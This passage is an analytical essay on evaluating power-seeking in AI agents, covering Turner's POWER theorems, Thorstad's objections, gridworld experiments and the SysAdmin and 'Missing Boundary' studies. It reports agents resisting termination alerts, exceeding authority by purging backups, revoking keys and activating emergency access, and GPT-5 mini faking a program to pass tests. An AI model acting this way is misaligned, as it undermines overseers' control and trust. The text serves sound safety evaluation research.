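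Whether a coarse model is faithful depends on which interventions are considered. In an example by Beckers and Halpern, 99 people vote on a proposition, and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A coarse model that records each group's total vote and the winner is faithful for interventions on the advertisements. It isn't suitable for studying a change to one person's vote, because that change has no clear equivalent in group totals.

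They also warn against adding variables together when different combinations with the same sum have different effects. A count of permissions is such a sum.

Beckers and Halpern criticise an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, "exact transformation", because it counts any two models, even unrelated ones, as exact transformations of each other when nobody intervenes and only one situation has nonzero probability. Their own definition, which *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts for similar reasons, derives the coarse version of each intervention from the map between states, so the analyst can't choose a convenient one. A stronger version requires the two models to agree for every possible intervention on the coarse variables.

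*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that the connection between the two levels is weaker when the definition allows few interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) explains that someone who could set every variable to any value could identify the entire causal model. Evaluators can't do this to a working company, but they can withdraw several permissions instead of one.

Some changes to a detailed model have no equivalent in the coarse one. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the detailed model records an object's speed, height and mass, while the coarse model records only its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone changes both energies by amounts that depend on the speed and height, which the coarse model doesn't record. They exclude this intervention so that the coarse model can be used. Replacing the AI model inside a deployed agent is probably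 similar, because it may change the agent's skill, spending and persuasiveness at once. An evaluator whose coarse measure passed tests on permission changes should therefore repeat the tests after replacing the AI model.

### Robinson's census figures

The inferences so far go from detailed records to coarse ones. The opposite inference, from groups to their members, has caused trouble in social science for decades. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) tested it using the 1930 US census. The table shows correlations with illiteracy, on a scale from −1 to 1. The state and region columns compare percentages of the population instead of individuals.

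| Characteristic | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy even has opposite signs for individuals and for states. Robinson's figures imply that 9.9% of foreign-born people aged 10 or over were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This can happen if immigrants settle mainly in states where the other residents are unusually literate.

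State totals can't reveal the pattern among individuals. They give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people in each state, but not the number of people who were both. Robinson's equation shows how the correlations are related:

state correlation = [ r − w × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ] / (a × b)

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, w is the average correlation among individuals within each state, and a and b measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly the two characteristics cluster by state. When clustering is weak, the equation divides a small difference by a small number, so small changes in the inputs can change the result a lot. For example, with r = 0.118 from the census and invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.15, the state correlation is −0.52 if w is 0.15 and +0.11 if w is 0.12.

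Robinson concluded that a group correlation is almost certainly not equal to the individual one. Part of the argument is too strong because it assumes that correlations are never larger within similar groups than in the whole population. By Robinson's own equation, the negative figures for place of birth are possible only if the correlation within states was larger than 0.118. The group and individual correlations could therefore be equal, although there is no reason to expect it. Wakefield (2009) writes in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs* that group data can estimate individual associations "in only very rare situations".

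Suppose a survey of 50 companies finds that those whose AI agents have more permissions also follow their agents' advice more often. Within each company, the agents with the most permissions could still have the least influence, for example if the company gives those permissions to agents that handle files and takes advice from other agents. Using larger groups can also make a relationship look stronger, as it did for race and illiteracy when Robinson moved from states to regions.

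### Tests for transfer

An evaluator who wants to apply a result at another level can run four tests, preferably on a copy of the real systems.

1. Change a permission, predict the effect on the higher-level measure, and see whether the prediction is right. If the company withdraws A's right to edit the price list, A's empowerment falls only from 10 bits to 9.999, but the number of objects it could affect falls from as many as 21,024 to 1,023. Conversely, giving C the right to edit 1,024 files would put it alongside A in the first two rows of the comparison table without changing what the committee decides. The evaluator should try several permissions, since a coarse measure can pass one such test by luck.
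2. Start the agent from two detailed situations that the coarse description merges, such as with and without a saved login, and give it the same task. If it reaches different coarse outcomes at different rates, the description omits something important. With 50 runs from each situation, the margin of error for the difference can be as large as ±20 percentage points, so only a large difference would be clear.
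3. Rank the same agents at both levels. Two unrelated rankings of three agents match one time in six, while two rankings of six agents match one time in 720, so a comparison needs more than a handful of agents. The evaluator should also compare the rankings separately in each environment, because EELMA's scores matched task success on most individual websites but much less well across them. Even a close match doesn't show that increasing one agent's score at the lower level would increase its score at the higher one, which requires the first test.
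4. List everyone who reads or acts on the agent's output, and compare their decisions with and without it. A's influence is zero in the comparison table only because of the assumption that its drafts change nobody's decisions. Customers of the online shop might respond to a price that A changed, but a sandbox has no customers. When nobody can make the comparison, the evaluator should report the agent's influence as unknown instead of zero.

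## What a gridworld result supports about deployed agents

Moving from a gridworld to a company changes the environment and the agent as well as the level of description. The agent in a gridworld study is often an ideal decision-maker whose behaviour is calculated by a computer. Researchers use gridworlds to show that an estimator works, that the structure of an environment favours some positions, or that trained agents will seek power. Gridworlds are well suited to the first two claims, but the third needs several more premises.

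### Checking an estimator or a safety method

A gridworld is small enough that an analyst can work out exact answers, so it is a good place to check a measurement method. Song and colleagues did this by comparing EELMA with exact counts before using it on websites. There is little reason to trust an estimator that gives wrong answers in a gridworld, and evaluators still have to test an accurate one on systems with far more states.

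The same asymmetry applies to tests of safety. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) describes its simple test environments as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is also unlikely to behave safely in the real world. In one of these environments, an agent that earns reward when its tomatoes look watered can put a bucket over its head so that it sees no dry ones. Good behaviour in the gridworlds is weaker evidence, since a developer could design an agent to pass those particular tests.

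### Calculating which positions give more power

In a gridworld, an analyst can calculate POWER for every cell. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, did this with help from Simon Suo for a 3-by-3 grid, a maze and an irregular grid of 220 cells. The agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Each cell's reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and an algorithm calculated the best policy for each set of rewards.

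Short-sighted agents had the most POWER at junctions and the least in dead ends. Far-sighted agents had the most in a few cells near the middle of the map. In the maze, an agent at a central junction was at most 7 steps from any cell, while an agent at an outlying junction with the same number of exits could be 10 steps from the best cell.

We can work out the two extremes for the 3-by-3 grid by hand.

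| Position | POWER when γ is close to 0 | POWER when γ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3/4 | 9/10 |
| Middle of a side | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| Centre | 5/6 | 9/10 |

When γ is close to 0, only the next step counts. An agent in a corner can stay or move to one of two other cells, so it gets the best of three reward draws, which averages 3/4. When γ is close to 1, the agent has time to reach the best of the nine cells from anywhere, so its starting position hardly matters.

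Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can differ by no more than 0.01, and cells ten steps apart by no more than 0.1. Harris's finding that POWER concentrates in central cells is therefore about relative values. The colours in the animated map run from the lowest to the highest value in each frame, so small and large gaps can look the same.

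This matters for software because many actions on a computer are reversible. Having the wrong folder open takes almost no power from a far-sighted agent, but losing an account or deleting data that has no backup can greatly reduce its power.

Harris thinks far-sighted agents might compete for the few central positions, but warns that experiments with one agent can't settle this. In later experiments with two agents, agents with unrelated goals tended to compete. Harris calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals will pursue the same intermediate goals. But the agents were designed to act optimally, and their goals were random. The experiments are good evidence about the structure of those environments, but they don't show what a trained model would do in them.

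### The argument from gridworlds to deployed agents

Someone who wants to conclude that deployed agents will seek power needs an argument like this one.

1. In many Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.
2. The deployed setting has the same kind of structure at the level of description in use.
3. The deployed agent is close to optimal for some goal, and that goal comes from a comparable distribution.
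4. The options in the model correspond to permissions, resources or influence in the deployed setting.

Therefore, deployed agents tend to seek power.

### What the theorem proves

Turner and colleagues proved a precise version of the claim about reward functions. For each policy, they record how often the agent visits each state, giving later visits less weight. Suppose an agent must choose between going left and going right. Under two conditions, going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left.

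- The set of visit records available after going right contains a copy of the set available after going left. To make the copy, the analyst may only swap pairs of states and leave the others alone.
- No third action leads to any of the same states.

For example, suppose going left leads to one final state, L, while going right lets the agent choose between two, R1 and R2. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Going left is better only in the two cases where L gets the 3. Swapping the rewards of L and R1 turns each of those into a case where going right is better, so right is better at least as often as left. Right is also better in the two cases where R2 gets the 3, which makes four of the six.

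The theorem counts every reshuffling of the rewards equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some than others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

This version holds at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues say the symmetries it requires are hard to satisfy. Their average-reward result, about avoiding dead ends, applies more widely because it compares only the long-run patterns an agent can settle into. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up on a single "game over" screen, while a surviving player can settle into thousands of other patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unlike the game's real score.

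The average-reward result describes where an agent ends up but implies little about its route. A robot that avoids settling in the middle of a room may still cross it. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals with very high values can raise it, while a count of goals weights each goal equally.

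In their discussion, they go beyond the theorems and conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

### Whether a deployment has the required structure

Real systems rarely contain exact copies. Suppose going left in the example always leads to L, but going right reaches the chosen state only 99% of the time and crashes the system otherwise. Swapping states can't turn a certain outcome into a 99% chance of one, so the theorem no longer applies. The conclusion would probably still hold for most goals, because a 1% risk of a crash seldom outweighs an extra option, but the evaluator would have to show that separately. Turner and colleagues leave irregular randomness of this kind, incomplete observation and nearly similar sets of options to future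 work.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a deeper objection with an environment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

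Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all the dream states as one, then the number of states doesn't determine its behaviour, and the fact that shutdown is a single state is no longer a reason to expect agents to avoid it.

The dilemma is a strong objection to counting states without asking which differences matter to an agent's goals. Dreamland depends on the same arithmetic as the five wordings of a shutdown message, which changed the share of goals that favoured staying on. The dilemma is a weaker objection to counting only outcomes that differ in ways that matter to the agent's goals. The goals that companies give their agents usually depend on which invoices get paid and which files exist, and rarely on what a sealed program is counting. Counted this way, shutdown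 is still one outcome and staying on offers many. But the evaluator now needs evidence about the agent's goals, which the structure of the environment can't provide.

### Whether the agent has a comparable goal

The theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues accept that trained agents are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, therefore drop the assumption of optimality and consider decision procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward function. If a procedure is easy enough to redirect, and there are more ways to aim it at keeping options open than at giving them up, most parameter settings lead to power-seeking. This result does not require optimal decisions, but it still relies on counting parameter settings.

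Thorstad argues that such a count shows little about any particular agent. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to being that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would increase the number of reshufflings that favour crime without making a crime any more likely. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an intelligent agent with decent, if imperfect, training, because its values come from a learning process and the reshufflings are therefore not all equally close alternatives.

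Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial reply. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if the agent has to choose whether to shut down in a new situation, it is likely to avoid shutdown. The argument depends on training leaving open what the agent wants in situations it hasn't met. Considering only goals consistent with training is more realistic than drawing a goal at random from all possible goals, but someone who accepts Thorstad's argument can still object that the remaining goals aren't equally likely. A model that learned from a vast range of human writing may carry its values into new situations much more reliably than an agent that learned to play one game.

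*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and that the trained agent need not care about reward itself. If so, a distribution over reward functions isn't a distribution over the goals of trained agents. Harris concedes this in a footnote, but explains that it doesn't affect the gridworld results because the agents there are optimal for the rewards they receive.

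Tarsney shows that even if the distribution of goals is impartial between outcomes, its other details can reverse a prediction. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose one of two powers.

- It can rule out one outcome, after which the other three are equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, after which the other three have a chance of 1/6 each.

An agent that likes three of the four outcomes would rule out the one it dislikes. That guarantees it a good outcome, while raising one outcome's chance to 1/2 would give it a good outcome only 5/6 of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome would instead raise that outcome's chance to 1/2, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/3. Both agents seek power, but an evaluator who knows only that can't predict which power each will choose. The evaluator also has to know whether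 the agent likes most of the outcomes or only a few.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies and refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model understood that the goal had limits, but it is much weaker evidence about behaviour, because a model can describe a rule correctly and still break it while working. In the SysAdmin tests described below, GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it read the test file and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers, though it would probably have said that this was wrong if asked.

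### Whether good behaviour survives a small change

The argument's converse is more useful to a company, which wants to know whether an agent that doesn't seek power in a test environment will still not seek it in a slightly different one. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, using resistance to shutdown as their example of power-seeking.

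"Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents" proves that, for nearly optimal policies, a small enough change to the environment won't make the agent take longer to shut down. It measures the change with a graded version of bisimulation, the exact grouping of states that give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. It also bounds how quickly the chance of not shutting down can grow as the environment changes, for policies that meet certain conditions. According to the paper, these conditions hold for various models, including language models.

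But they also show that this stability fails in some natural cases, where an arbitrarily small change can produce an agent that never shuts down. An evaluator therefore has to check which case applies before relying on a sandbox test. The distance between the sandbox and the deployed system is also hard to measure. A company can compare two gridworlds state by state, but it can't list the states of its payroll system, and replacing dummy passwords with real ones may be a large change even if the screens look identical.

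### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal is easier to achieve from that position, so the prediction depends less on which goal the agent has.

Suppose an agent can try to improve its position but will end up with nothing if it fails. The attempt increases its expected value if the chance of failure is below 1 − V₁/V₂, where V₁ is the value of its present position and V₂ is the value of the better one. For V₁ and V₂, the table uses k/(k + 1), the average value of a permanent choice among k options with evenly spread rewards.

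| Options now | Options if it succeeds | Largest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 11% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 33% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 5% |

An individual agent's limit would depend on its own rewards. In general, an agent with few options and a chance of gaining very many has a reason to take large risks, while one that already has good options does not.

Most present deployments don't offer anything like absolute power. If agent A gained permission to edit another folder of drafts, it would have more options, but they would hardly help with a goal such as writing clear drafts. Tarsney also expects power-seeking to predict little in a world like ours, with many powerful actors, because seeking power there is risky and can rule out attractive alternatives, such as a quiet life.

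Thorstad adds that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of escape, because fairness and the law matter too. Thorstad therefore distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad mainly argues against the third. A company worried about an agent collecting spare credentials needs only the second, which much weaker evidence could support. But Thorstad's objections to counting reshufflings apply to both the second and third claims.

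### Whether options stand for permissions, money or influence

In the model, an option is a pattern of states that an agent can visit. An evaluator who treats a permission as an option should check whether the permission leads to outcomes that differ with respect to the agent's goals. For example, Agent A's 1,024 files count as one option if its goal depends only on whether any file changes.

Money fits the model fairly well, because an agent with a larger budget can usually still spend less. Influence fits badly, because giving up options can increase it. One reader of Harris's post described a buyer and a seller who would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a car. If the buyer makes a binding public promise never to pay more than $5,000, the seller does best to accept that price. Similarly, an agent that can't approve more than $5,000 may get a better price from a supplier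 than an agent with a higher limit.

Seeking power for oneself also differs from taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend can therefore determine the outcome without anyone losing anything. Power becomes competitive when people want different things and won't defer to one another. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

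Harris found a case between these extremes in the gridworld with two agents. The stronger agent could trap the other in a dead-end corridor by standing at its entrance, but would have had few moves there. It preferred to keep its own options open, yet positions from which it could have blocked the corridor were still more valuable to it. This shows how an incentive to control someone else can arise from the structure of the environment alone. But the agent representing a human can only move between cells. It can't call a colleague, change the rules or switch the other agent off.

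### SysAdmin: power-seeking by software agents

Tests on software agents avoid some of these problems because the options are real commands and the agents are trained models. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a sandboxed Linux computer. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and its test results.

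Each model ran ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. One set was neutral. The others added a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, or both.

A model counted as seeking power if it acquired access or resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. For example, an agent asked to set up secure logins might also add its own key to the administrator's account. A language model judged every task and flagged 51. People reviewed these and rejected 11, leaving 40, or about 1.4% of all tasks.

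Azarm and colleagues also separately recorded whether models refused to abandon a task when a security alert told them to. The table shows the corrected rate of power-seeking and the average score for this resistance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Power-seeking | Resistance to changing goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.029 |
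| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the 40 cases. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of its score to confusion, because it often finished a task and started the next one on the list without instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. An agent that misunderstands its job can therefore take unrequested actions that look like power-seeking.

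If the resistance scores counted, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first instead of third. It rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of its runs. The paper's own definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, and an agent that ignores an order to stop is resisting oversight, at least in a practical sense.

The refusals also have an innocent explanation. The alerts contained the right code but arrived as ordinary user messages, and Opus reasoned that an attacker could have copied the code from its instructions. Azarm and colleagues had no way to send Claude models a message with higher authority mid-conversation. A deployed agent should be suspicious of strangers who tell it to stop, so the refusals are partly due to how the alerts were sent. But an agent that rejects genuine stop orders is hard for the company to control, whatever its reasons.

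The low rates are also less certain than they look. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 times with explicit instructions to gain privileges and ignore termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs, but each run contained ten tasks, and the main results count tasks. These runs averaged only 0.093 for overall power-seeking, compared with 0.060 for the same model without the instructions. If these scores are shares of tasks, the judge flagged only about one task in ten even with those instructions. The control therefore shows that the judge can catch blatant power-seeking somewhere in a run, but not that it catches nearly every instance.

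The people who checked the judge reviewed only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that it called harmless. They agreed with it every time and assumed that it was right about the rest. If it had been wrong about 1% of the 2,749, the 27 additional cases would have raised the overall rate from 1.4% to 2.4%. The judge was also instructed not to flag unnecessary administrator commands where these were standard practice, so the rates exclude some of the excess permissions that an evaluator at the permission level would count.

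The results are more relevant to the premise about goals than to the one about structure. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks in which extra access would be useful but unnecessary, and these models rarely took it. That is evidence against the view that any capable agent will take extra power whenever it is available. Threatening the models with termination didn't raise the rate. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks in the threat-only condition and 14 of 700 in the neutral one.

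However, the rate was 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% on tasks that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, which had no confirmed cases, usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. The low average may therefore depend on how easy the tasks were and how soon the models gave up, both of which could change as companies give agents longer work. All seven models date from February 2026 or earlier.

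The sandbox may also have limited how much power the agents could gain. Azarm and colleagues write that the agents knew about their "root permissions", the full administrator rights on a Linux computer. Those rights already give an agent most of the power that the computer can offer, and a sandbox has no bank account or second computer worth reaching.

### Missing rules and available actions

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what makes agents exceed their instructions during ordinary work. They varied three things independently.

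- Goal pressure, such as a release deadline.
- Whether the agent could still see the rules that limited it. Long tasks can overfill the context window, so wrappers often replace earlier text with a summary, and the summary can leave out rules.
- Whether the software let the agent carry out an unauthorised action. A permitted way to finish the task always remained available.

Five models worked in a simulated environment on tasks such as sorting a mailbox, moving a dataset and releasing software. Ying and colleagues counted loss of control only when an unauthorised action changed the environment, not when an agent merely considered one. Each cell of this table covers 300 runs.

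| | No unauthorised action possible | Unauthorised action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules still visible | 0% | 9% |
| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the design, since an agent can't carry out an action that doesn't exist. Comparing 9% with 55% shows the effect of the missing rules. Goal pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% among runs in which the rules were missing and an unauthorised action was possible.

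Ying and colleagues then tried ten further kinds of task that combined goal pressure, missing rules and an available unauthorised action, and found a 62% rate of loss of control. When they repeated the tasks with the rules visible, the rate was zero in 250 runs. They conclude that restoring the rules eliminated loss of control, but this holds only for those ten tasks, because agents in the first study broke visible rules in 9% of runs. In four of the tasks, they also tested summaries. There was again no loss of control when the summaries kept the rules. When the summaries left them out, the rate was 87%, though these were the four tasks with the highest rates.

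This is stronger evidence about deployments than about power-seeking. An agent that no longer knows it must wait for the release manager's approval may go ahead because it believes it is allowed to. Suppose agent A has permission to edit 1,024 drafts, its instructions limit it to 40 of them, and a summary omits that instruction. A's permissions and power are unchanged, but it may now edit the other 984 without wanting to gain anything. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the rules in the summary, or remove it by withdrawing A's permission to edit those 984 drafts.

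Many of the unauthorised actions also closed off options. Agents purged recovery copies of data, revoked keys that were in use and placed binding orders with suppliers. From Turner and colleagues' theorem, one would expect optimal agents with random goals to avoid many such irreversible steps. Some other actions did give an agent more access. In one task, agents activated an emergency access route in 88% of runs, and in another they granted a privileged role in 20%. An evaluator looking for evidence of power-seeking should examine those actions separately and check whether the agent kept the access after finishing the task.

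The study gives limited support to the premise about structure, since what an agent can do depends on the permissions in its environment. On the ten further tasks, the models had the same tools and the same missing rules, but their rates ranged from 30% for Tencent's Hy4 to 92% for MiniMax M2.7, and an evaluator who knew only the environment couldn't have predicted either figure.

### What these tests omit about institutions

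Neither study includes an institution. The security alerts in SysAdmin came from a script, and the approval rules in the study by Ying and colleagues were sentences in a prompt, with no manager who might refuse, delay or ask a question. Agent C would score zero in both tests however much it influenced the committee, because neither environment contains anyone who takes advice.

People also respond to what agents do. After an agent exceeds its authority, a company may revoke its access or assign someone to check its work, and a supplier may cancel a suspicious order. Such responses can make power-seeking less worthwhile, but they can fail when staff are busy or trust the agent too much. A simulated tool that always gives the same result for the same command can't show which will happen.

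To measure a deployed agent's power, an evaluator needs to include the people who act on its output. For agent B, that could mean sending the payment office a few fraudulent approvals that look like B's, with senior managers' consent, and recording how many the staff stop. For agent C, it means randomising its recommendations. A sandbox test is still useful preparation, because if an agent hoards credentials on a test computer, the company already has a reason to limit its access.
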